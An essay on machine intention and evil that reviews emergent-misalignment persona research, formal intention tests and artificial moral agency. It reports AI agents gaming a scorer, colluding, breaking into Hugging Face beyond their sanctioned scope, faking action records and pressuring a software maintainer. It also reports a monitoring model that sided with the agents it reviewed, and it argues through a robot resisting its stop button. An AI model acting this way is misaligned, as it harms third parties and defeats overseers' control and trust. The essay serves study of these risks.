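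Nadaf's result also doesn't settle the Waluigi question. The model had already been trained to be helpful, and that training could have created or sharpened the reckless persona. Nadaf mentions work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) that traces such directions to the first stage of training, when a model only learns to predict text. That would explain how a helpful model can portray a villain without the Waluigi effect. A direct test would measure how hard the same model must be pushed before it misbehaves, both before and after its helpfulness training.

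An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) comes closer to a real waluigi. Nadaf reports that they pushed a model away from the harmful persona while fine-tuning it on bad examples, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that because the training rewards bad answers, it has to build a stronger tendency towards them to overcome the push. But they ran each version of the experiment once, on one small model, and Nadaf's method of removing the persona completely had the opposite effect.

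Complete removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure took out something specific to misalignment or the ability to represent any character at all, and did not test whether the model remained generally useful. A milder method, which restricted where the training could make changes, reduced misalignment slightly but did much more damage to the model's ability to portray a competent villain on request. That ability is useful to novelists and perhaps to fraud investigators.

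Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the bundle from a model after its bad training, only about a third of the misalignment went away. The persona seems necessary for the disposition to form in this model, but it isn't the only way a trained disposition affects behavior.

### One villain or several

More than one internal feature can make a model give misaligned answers, although the phrase "the evil persona" suggests a single character controlled by a single feature. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features across their four models, based on how much the features had changed in fine-tuning and on descriptions such as "manipulation" or "sarcasm". They turned each one up in a well-behaved model, and 25 of them (20%) produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest is normally active when someone tries to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned,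 compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning in any of their models. Randomly chosen features, which they tested in three of the models, almost never had an effect.

The 25 features produced different kinds of villain. One model answered the same question with fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, rigid rules about how men and women should behave, or calls to mobilise the masses, depending on which feature was turned up.

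Turning a feature down did not always reverse the effect of turning it up. In two of the four models, the feature that was most effective at causing misalignment did not reliably correct it across fields when turned down. Some of the most effective corrections came from strengthening features that bad training had weakened. In a model with bad medical training, strengthening a feature that marks polite uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to about 1%. Polite uncertainty is not really the opposite of wanting to be worshipped, so a model's good and bad conduct are connected but less directly opposed than the two-number example suggests.

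Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin summarise, studied a wider range of characters by having three models play 275 roles and finding the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles far from it, such as ghost, demon, sage and nomad. Since sage and demon fall at the same end, the largest difference inside these models is apparently between acting as an assistant and acting as anyone else, not between good and evil.

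Even a misaligned model may not present a consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of one model, each on a different set of bad examples. They then gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave harmful answers. The legal and security versions each answered more than 90% of questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

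The second group also tended to disown its very harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code version one of its real answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. An early analysis of internal activity suggests that this happens because the direction for harmful behaviour is almost at right angles to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned, so a model can move along one without moving along the other. Nobody has yet confirmed this finding by steering the model's activity.

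Two other accounts are also correlational. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that a model acquires a stable character in fine-tuning and that this character controls its behaviour across subjects. They found that activity along an evil direction rose together with evil answers, but they did not change the activity to see its effect, and they say the evidence isn't causal. Their comparison of training sets is more informative. Models that learned from deliberately evil answers did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, while models that learned from merely incorrect advice did worse. Socrates would have expected this result, since harming on purpose leaves the skill intact.

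To find out where harmful features come from, Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the ones that activate these features most. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. This fits Nardo's point about stories, but a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it, and the web documents were only a substitute for the models' actual training texts, which are undisclosed. Fine-tuning on edited versions of the documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material led to misalignment in up to 10% of answers.

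### Portraying malice and having it

The steering experiments support a limited form of the symmetry claim. A model that can write as someone who cares about a patient can also write as someone who wants the patient to suffer, and researchers can move it from one to the other without teaching it anything new about medicine. This is unsurprising, because a model has to recognise cruelty to comfort a victim of abuse or refuse to help with a poisoning, and the ability to recognise cruelty is much of what it needs to write it.

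Steering experiments can't establish whether a model has something like malice or only portrays a malicious character. A push along the persona direction could increase the malice or change which character the model portrays, and the answers look the same in both cases. Asking the model doesn't help either, because Weckauff and colleagues' models gave opposite descriptions of themselves while behaving in similarly harmful ways.

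Beckmann and Butlin discuss a finding by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who identified a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In its usual role as an assistant, the model scores high on this direction for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. Under the evil persona, it scores high for phishing. One could conclude that the preferences belong to the character, as Iago's hatred belongs to Iago and not to Shakespeare. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the possibility that a stable persona itself has beliefs and desires, if anything in a language model does. On that view, there would be no author behind the persona who was only pretending to be malicious. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether anything of this kind is conscious.

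The experiments are also weak evidence of how often each side appears in use. Nadaf's untouched model gave no misaligned answers until somebody pushed it, and turning up four out of five of Vetter and colleagues' candidate features had no effect. The experiments don't settle whether chatbots become cruel more readily than kind, as Lulla's early results suggested. The alignment score measures how far an answer is from being harmful, and a well-behaved model already scores near the top. When Nadaf removed the harmful persona during training, the average score was about 93 out of 100 instead of 34, which left almost no room to detect any extra kindness. A fair comparison would need a scale with an ordinary polite answer in the middle and cruelty as far below it as devotion is above it.

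## What it takes for a machine to intend harm

The steering experiments could not show whether a language model has malice or only portrays it. But intending harm does not require malice. A burglar who knocks out a guard intends to hurt him, even if he bears the guard no ill will and would have preferred an empty building. A machine might likewise intend harm without wanting anyone to suffer. Computer scientists have defined intention precisely enough to look for it in a program.

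Suppose a delivery robot knocks a pedestrian down. The fall could relate to the robot's aims in four ways:

- End: someone has set the robot to earn points for falls, and it leaves its route to cause one.
- Means: the pedestrian is standing in a doorway, and the robot knocks them over to get through.
- Foreseen side effect: the robot takes the quickest line along a narrow pavement and predicts that it will clip the pedestrian, whose fall does nothing to speed up the delivery.
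- Unforeseen side effect: the robot's camera has mistaken the pedestrian for a shadow.

The robot intends the fall only when it is an end or a means.

### The doctrine of double effect

Many people would judge the doorway case worse than the pavement case even if the pedestrian broke the same wrist in both. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with the doctrine. He argued, against Augustine, that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary.

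Later Catholic writers set four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard example is two bomber pilots who will certainly kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the deaths because they will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber is attacking a military target and would be just as successful if the civilians had left. The doctrine forbids the terror bombing and may permit the tactical bombing. It doesn't excuse every side effect, because the fourth condition still applies, and the philosopher Michael Walzer adds that agents must accept some risk or loss themselves to keep the harm small. The pavement robot fails both requirements, because saving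 a few minutes isn't worth breaking someone's wrist and the robot could have taken a detour.

Warren Quinn's explanation of the ranking is that the terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians in his plan because their involvement is useful to him, whereas the tactical bomber has no use for them. On a reading of Aquinas given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who make killing their goal will fit their efforts to it, and so act more viciously than self-defence requires. This second explanation applies well to machines. If the pedestrian keeps their balance, the robot in the doorway case has a reason to hit them again, harder, while the robot in the pavement case drives on. This difference would matter to anyone nearby, and it doesn't depend on the robot having feelings.

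Almost any injury can look like a side effect if we describe the means narrowly enough. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The doorway robot needs the pedestrian out of the way, but it doesn't need the pedestrian's wrist to break. Quinn avoids the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately used the victim, not whether the injury itself was useful. However, his version also applies to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades, because the soldier uses his own body as a shield. Defenders of the doctrine had wanted to count his death as a side effect.

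T. M. Scanlon rejects the doctrine more thoroughly. He thinks an agent's intentions can show what was wrong with its reasoning but can't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Even if he is right, intention would be worth looking for in a machine, because faulty reasoning that caused one injury can cause another.

### A test of intention

A formal test comes from Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the idea and ask what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Stripped of its notation, their condition is:

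U(act) ≤ U(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

If guaranteeing an outcome would raise the score the agent expects from some alternative to at least the score it expects from the act it chose, then the agent chose that act to bring about the outcome.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering on time and 6 for delivering late, and that in the first case it also earns 5 for a fall. Its alternatives are to stay on its route, to wait at the doorway, or to take a detour round the pavement:

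| Case | Score for knocking the pedestrian down | Score for the alternative | Score for the alternative if the pedestrian falls anyway | Does the robot intend the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for falls | 6 + 5 = 11 | 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Yes |
| Doorway | 10 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Pavement | 10 | 6 | 6 | No |

If the pedestrian in the doorway were about to slip on ice, the robot could wait a moment and drive through, so it would have no reason to hit them. In the pavement case, the detour would be no quicker if the pedestrian were going to fall anyway, so the robot would still have a reason to take the pavement. It does intend to arrive on time in that case, because if the detour also got it there on time, it would score 10 on either route.

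The formula treats ends and means alike. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the fall would still be worth points if it led to nothing else.

The robot that saw only a shadow can't intend the fall, because the test uses the agent's own picture of the world, and the robot's picture contains no pedestrian. Halpern discusses an old example, as do Ward and colleagues, in which a man called Louis is driving to murder his uncle. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

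The simple version of the test fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. In another of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 points from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death. The full definitions use the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove his reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here the set contains both deaths. If Louis gained 100 points from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, the set would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

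The problem of closeness returns when someone has to choose the model's variables. Halpern considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern suggests that the single variable suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. By the same reasoning, whether the doorway robot intends a broken wrist depends on whether its model distinguishes falling from being hurt. This result is uncomfortable because a robot with a cruder model of the human body would count as intending worse things.

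What an agent intended also depends on which alternative we compare its act with, much as the amount of harm depended on the default. Halpern describes a man who can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes dry, or do nothing. The man saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George, but compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to spare his shoes. This is as close as the test comes to describing callousness. The pavement robot never intends the fall, but when we compare its act with the detour, it does intend to save the time that preventing a fall would have taken.

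Lawyers sometimes define intent more broadly. Ward and colleagues say that their test captures only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. Indirect intent also covers side effects that were almost certain, so a person who blows up a plane to collect the insurance intends to murder the passengers. If the pavement robot was almost sure to hit the pedestrian, it would intend the fall in this wider sense. Much of the difference between indifference and intention would then disappear, for people as well as robots.

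### Trying the test on real programs

A program's picture of the world is hard to examine directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, in which researchers fix an outcome in the program's surroundings and see whether the program acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

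Their clearest case uses earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin is always at the far right in the usual levels. When researchers put the coin in front of a program that had trained on those levels, the program kept running to the far end, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for running there. A program that had trained with coins in many places took the coin and stopped heading for the end. Both programs would have behaved the same way in an ordinary level, so researchers could tell their aims apart only by moving the coin.

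Language models are harder to test, because usually the only way to guarantee an outcome is to tell the model it will happen. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which by the test means it had intended to get the user medical attention.

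The test went wrong in a third case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user claimed to know how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the instructions all along, and the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the added sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make the explosive.

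The behavioural version is also easy to satisfy. A thermostat stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed, so it counts as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent. The test identifies a structure of aims in a machine, which is enough to predict what the machine will do if its first attempt fails. It leaves open whether anything inside the machine resembles a person's sense of meaning to do something.

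### Harm through indifference

According to a well-known argument, the main danger from machines comes from their lack of any attitude towards us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, remarked in 2008 that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. The reasoning is that agents with very different goals will share some intermediate goals. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do more of it with more energy, money and computing power, and it will usually fail if someone switches it off.

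Ward and colleagues' test covers such intermediate goals. In their example, a robot built to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. Each is a step towards getting the coffee, and the robot would skip any step whose result was already guaranteed.

A robot's reason to stop people from switching it off depends little on its goal. Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for a delivery, but there is a 30% chance that a passer-by will press its stop button and leave it with nothing. Its average score is then 7. If shielding the button deducts 1 point and always works, the average rises to 9, so the robot has a reason to shield the button whether it is delivering medicine or weapons.

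The remark about atoms treats as one two kinds of harm that the doctrine of double effect separates. If a machine takes electricity that a town needs, the cold houses are a side effect, because the machine would take the electricity even if the town were empty. If it injures someone to keep them from the stop button, the injury, or something very close to it, is a means to that end. So a machine that gives no weight to people can still come to intend harm to them once they can interfere with it. If its first attempt fails, it has the same reason to try again as the doorway robot.

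The argument assumes that the robot's goal assigns no value to being stopped. If the robot also earned 10 points when someone stopped it, shielding the button would only lose it a point. But it would then have no reason to prefer a difficult delivery to being stopped. Even when an action would serve its goal, a trained program may not plan far enough ahead to take it. And language models, which learn from human writing, may not be indifferent. GPT-4's answer about the ambulance looks more like caring conduct, while emergent misalignment produced answers that looked more like malice.

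A common reply is that people have always done harm through indifference. A factory owner who dumps solvent in a river, knowing it will spoil the wells downstream, gives no weight to the people who drink from them. He doesn't intend to poison anyone, since he would dump the solvent even if the wells were dry. An army may shell a village because of the road behind it, and a driver may read messages at the wheel. The pavement robot's aims have the same structure as theirs. The reply seems right that the harm is of the same kind. If a program spoiled the wells just as badly, it is hard to see why its lack of concern should make the harm different from the owner's.

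The factory owner's indifference still differs from the program's because it is selective. He cares about his own family and would probably stop polluting if they lived downstream. Seeing the sick children might also move him, because he has a capacity for concern that he is failing to use. A program whose goal has no term for human welfare would make no such exceptions, and more information about the children would only make its predictions more accurate. However, its designers could add such a term, which nobody can do to a factory owner. The program's complete indifference is a good reason to expect more harm from it and to respond differently, by changing its goal instead of appealing to its conscience.

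### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. The fullest outside account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

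The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked so they could get passing marks on impossible tasks.

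The record contains a naturally occurring version of the intention test. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they continued the attack. Getting the answers therefore can't have been a sufficient reason for it. The agents believed that the scorer would also check *how* an agent had found its answer, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about this. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Because the agents were pursuing something that was useful only if their mistaken belief was true, a test of intention has to use what the agents believed, even where they were wrong.

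By this reasoning, the intrusion was a means, because the agents would have had little reason to enter Hugging Face's systems if they could have learned about the scorer some other way. The trouble and expense they caused the company were side effects, since neither helped them with the scorer. A defender of the agents could use the problem of closeness to argue that they intended only to read some files. Quinn's version of the doctrine rules out this defense because the agents deliberately used the company's property to get what they wanted, though not out of malice.

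It is less clear whether the agents were indifferent. METR reports that they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents' research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to take part and described the activity as malicious in its reasoning. An agent that notes an ethical objection and goes ahead may be giving the objection no weight, or too little to stop it. Researchers could tell which is true by raising the stakes and seeing whether the agent stops. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

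The incident also fits the argument about intermediate goals only partly. As the argument predicts, the agents looked for access and information that would help with almost any of their tasks. But many of them also risked their own tasks to help the group. Some recruited others that had little of their budget left, pressing them to try experiments that might wreck their own runs. Some of these runs crashed. An agent whose only aim was its own score would have refused, unless it had already given up on passing.

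In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. The report covers 122 runs and includes pressure on the maintainer of a real piece of software, the person who looks after its code. Pressure is a clearer example of harm as a means than the intrusion was. People press someone to get a response, and if the maintainer had already done what the agent wanted, the agent would have had no reason to press. In structure this is closer to the terror bomber than to the tactical one, although the harm to the maintainer was tiny by comparison.

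### What a reasoning trace can prove

Much of what METR reports about motives comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included these traces. The transcripts are a better record of an attack than investigators usually get when the intruder is human, but they support some conclusions much better than others.

What an agent writes before it acts is good evidence of foresight. If it writes that a target is out of scope and then attacks it, we can rule out the case of the robot that saw only a shadow. Such writing is weaker evidence of intention, because intention concerns what the agent would have done otherwise. A model could write down a reason that has no influence on what it does next, just as people sometimes explain their choices with reasons that played no part in them. The direct way to check is to run the agent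 again with the supposed aim already satisfied. METR could not do this with the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either.

The attack faded when it failed to produce anything useful about the scorer, as we would expect if the aim was to get information. But a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR doesn't know, so the timing is only weak evidence of that aim.

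A trace is also less trustworthy if the model expects someone to judge it. It is somewhat reassuring that the agents put great effort into disguising their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, which may be why. Every reason METR found for tampering with the records was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. However, at least 96 transcripts contained faked records of actions. Those were small, obvious experiments, and METR can't rule out subtler ones that it missed.

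The weakest part of this evidence may be the analysis of the transcripts. Most were far too long for three people to read, so METR's team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. This model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, it did not say plainly that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code with a harmless description, and a second review suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the other agents had approved. METR warns that its account of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable. Its finding about the scorer is fairly secure, since the agents' behaviour independently supports it. The finding that they acted partly out of helpfulness towards their peers depends more on what they wrote, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some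 settings, so their friendly language may reflect habit more than their reason for acting.

### The agent's aim and its operator's

Writers who call a harm by an agent "unintentional" often mean that no human wanted it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. The paper is about tracing agents to the accounts that run them, so it makes sense to sort harms by whether the operator, the person or company that deployed the agent, meant to cause them. The paper treats the Hugging Face break-in as unintentional. That is true of OpenAI, whose instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness, but the agents themselves planned the break-in over several days.

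Sorting by both aims gives four combinations, most of them from Chocron and colleagues' own examples:

| | The agent aims at the harm | The agent does not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or user aims at it | An agent in a romance scam wins people's trust in order to cheat them | A model translates dangerous instructions that it does not recognise |
| The operator or user does not | An agent with instructions to reduce cancellations finds that guilt works, and harasses customers | A badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service |

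The agent that harasses customers shows why the operator's aim and the agent's aim need separate names. The operator wanted fewer cancellations and might be appalled to learn about the messages. The agent uses customers' guilt as a means to that end, because it would have no reason to write to them if they already felt guilty enough. If a customer doesn't respond, it has a reason to send something worse. Someone who considered only the operator's intention would classify the harassment as an accident, like the price-monitoring agent's case, and miss that it is likely to escalate. Responsibility for the messages is a separate question, and an operator can be at fault for an outcome that nobody in the company wanted.

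An agent can also intend harm without being capable of wrongdoing. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accepts that computers can be intentional systems, meaning systems to which we can usefully ascribe purposes. On his view, moral agents are only a subset of intentional systems, and Spiegel compares artificial agents to infants and complex animals in the remainder. A dog that knocks a child over to get a sandwich intends the fall by the same test as the doorway robot, but hardly anyone thinks the dog has broken a duty to the child.

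## Whether a machine can wrong a person, and whether being killed by one is worse

Theologians and philosophers have long divided evils into two classes. Natural evil covers earthquakes, floods, disease and attacks by animals, so it would include the dog knocking over the child. Moral evil covers acts that people are responsible for, such as torture and war. In this debate "evil" means severe damage that nothing justifies, so a flood can be an evil even though nobody is wicked. Harm by an artificial agent fits awkwardly into either class, because people built the machine but perhaps nobody chose what it did.

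### The case for a third class

Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, propose a third class of evil, artificial evil. They define an action as evil if it severely and unnecessarily damages, or could so damage, the welfare of whatever it acts on. The action must have a source and a victim, but the source doesn't have to want or understand anything. Only actions are evil in the primary sense, and an agent is evil derivatively if it regularly produces such actions.

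On this account, anything that produces an effect is an agent. An agent is artificial if people created it, and autonomous if it senses its surroundings and pursues its own goals without anyone intervening.

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A person, an animal | A robot, a computer virus |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, pollution |

Moral evil comes from people who are responsible for what they do. Natural evil comes from floods, earthquakes, animals, and people who cannot be held responsible, such as a healthy person who unknowingly carries a disease. Everything in the right-hand column produces artificial evil. The paper gives two examples, a patient who dies because traffic delayed the ambulance and a monitor that restarts during an operation because its software clashes with other programs.

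The obvious objection is that artificial evil is really moral evil, because people make the machines and should answer for them. Floridi and Sanders accept this for artificial agents that are not autonomous, such as pollution, which is an extension of the people who cause it, as a tool is. But they think the maker of an autonomous agent is more like a parent. Parents may share the blame for what a child does, but we don't normally transfer the child's guilt to them.

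If that is accepted, neither example is a case of irreducible artificial evil. Traffic counts as non-autonomous, so the death in the ambulance is a moral evil. The monitor isn't pursuing a goal of its own when it restarts, so it probably belongs in the same category. The comparison with parents is weak too, because a child grows up and takes over the blame. The paper goes on to compare artificial agents to pets, which can do a lot of damage without being responsible for it, but people readily blame owners for what their pets do.

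The objection is stronger if it also covers accidents. Suppose the hospital's dosing program learns from its patients, and its revised rule gives too high a dose to people with a rare kidney condition. If the hospital should have tested the new rule on such patients, somebody was at fault. If no reasonable test would have caught the error, the overdose resembles a rare allergic reaction to a well-tested drug, which is bad luck. So every case seems to be either somebody's fault or an accident.

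Floridi and Sanders reply that "bad luck" and "technical incident" are only admissions of ignorance. That doesn't seem right, because we might know exactly which molecule caused the allergic reaction and still call it bad luck if nobody could have been expected to prevent it. They also point out that whoever supplies a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions others make by tossing it, and that some programs decide at random or learn from experience. But a doctor who tosses the coin to set a dose is still responsible, even if the supplier is not.

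The third class is useful because it shows that the dose was chosen by a process that may choose the same one again and so needs correcting. But it doesn't show that the patient suffered a new kind of wrong, because the definition mentions only damage. The paper also counts programs and data as possible victims, and avoids the word "harm" because it suggests a creature with a nervous system. A virus that corrupts the hospital's database would then do evil to the database, but most of us would say it harms the hospital and its patients.

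### Moral agents that nobody can blame

In a second paper, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call some machines moral agents. They give three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

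A dosing program that raises the dose when a reading falls is interactive. If it also switches to a night-time schedule without an outside signal, it is autonomous. If it revises the schedule after seeing how patients respond, it is adaptable. An ordinary thermostat is interactive but not autonomous or adaptable.

Whether something meets the criteria for being an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to record. A nurse who sees only the pump's doses sees a program that changes its own rule. An engineer who reads the code might see one fixed rule that takes past results as an input, and under that description the program doesn't adapt. Both can be right, even though the pump is an agent in the nurse's description and a mere mechanism in the engineer's.

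Morality then works as a threshold on the recorded features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the limit is 60 milligrams, a program that gives 999,999 correct doses and one dose of 61 is evil by this standard, and so is a nurse who makes a single mistake in a long career. The standard may work well as an alarm, but people don't normally call a nurse evil for one mistake.

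These moral agents need no free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organisations can also qualify, which the paper presents as an advantage of its approach. It accepts as a drawback that artificial agents qualify too. Moral agents in the usual sense have duties and can rightly be blamed for breaking them, so the paper uses the term in a much weaker sense. The dosing program is a moral agent in this weaker sense, but we can't conclude from this that it has duties.

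Brey (2014) offers a vocabulary that avoids this risk. He calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", as an alternative to treating artefacts as moral agents. The pump is a moral factor because the patient's kidneys depend on it, but calling it one doesn't suggest that anyone could reproach it. Brey adds that some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but will probably still lack important features of human agents.

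### Whether a wrong requires a duty

If a patient has a right not to be poisoned, others have a duty not to poison the patient. On the usual view, violating the right is the same act as breaking the duty. A program without duties therefore can't violate anyone's rights, and a patient it poisoned would have no more complaint against it than against lightning.

Some people find it hard to accept that a machine can't wrong a person, because being run over by a self-driving car doesn't seem like being hit by a falling tree. The philosopher Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, which would allow a car to violate one. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, objects that morality places no constraints on a boulder or a tiger, so neither can violate a right. Thomson's view would give victims a stronger claim to compensation than mere bad luck would, but we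 don't need it to justify paying them, since a government can compensate people for a flood without supposing that the river violated their rights.

Engineers could also build machines that behave as though they had duties. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. In a moral version, the man receives descriptions of dilemmas and sends out correct verdicts from a book. A pump that worked like this could be very safe. If its rulebook failed, the pump would have made an error, but it is difficult to see how it could have broken a duty, since it never knew that it had one.

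A better approach is to look for the duties of other people. Builders who do shoddy work in an earthquake zone can wrong people, although the earthquake cannot. Similarly, a hospital can wrong a patient through its use of a program that can't wrong anyone itself. The worry about responsibility gaps comes from the remaining cases, in which everybody took proper care.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel

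If a machine had duties, it could wrong people directly. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no machine can have duties unless it is sentient, by which she means able to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak, insult people and betray them, all without guilt, sympathy or pleasure. Véliz thinks algorithms are already partial zombies, because they do some of the things people do and feel nothing.

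Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself by reasons, and be answerable to others for what it does.
2. A moral reason is something that matters to the agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. So a being that cannot feel is not a moral agent.

Suppose a woman is struggling with her shopping and a robot offers to carry it. A neighbour would see her aching arms as a reason to help, but in the robot they only trigger an instruction, because it has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. The robot's values, in Véliz's phrase, are just "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights.

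In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Canadian Journal of Philosophy, 2025), Semler defends the opposite view. Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is having information available for memory and reasoning. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but argues that it could have each of four capacities central to moral agency without phenomenal consciousness.

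The simplest of these is intentional action. Someone can want a marker pen in order to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting it. The next is the use of moral concepts. The concept we use to think about another person's pain doesn't include feeling it, and a being with only that concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop.

Responding to moral reasons takes more. In Semler's example, a man chooses between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would injure nobody. He responds to the moral reason if he notices that the quick route would injure someone, counts that against it, and would have taken it if nobody had been in the way. Finally, moral understanding is the ability to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and to extend them to new cases.

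Véliz and Semler could agree about everything a moral zombie would do. They disagree about whether the badness of pain is a reason for a zombie that knows pain is bad for others and acts on that knowledge. Véliz says that only a being with feelings can feel the pull of reasons. Semler says that people usually come to act on reasons by feeling this pull, but that it isn't the only way to do so.

Much of the argument is about how closely our own experience must match another's for us to understand why their suffering matters. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is one, and we can see that hurting an octopus is wrong without any idea of what it is like to be one. Véliz replies that we don't need to have felt every pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt *some* pain. Semler doubts that such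 limited experience is enough. A person who has only been sad shouldn't claim to understand depression, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the claim.

Semler admits that the case for moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, since every known being with moral understanding is also conscious. All the people in the paper's examples can feel something. Semler's more modest claim is that defenders of a sentience requirement now need to explain what feeling adds.

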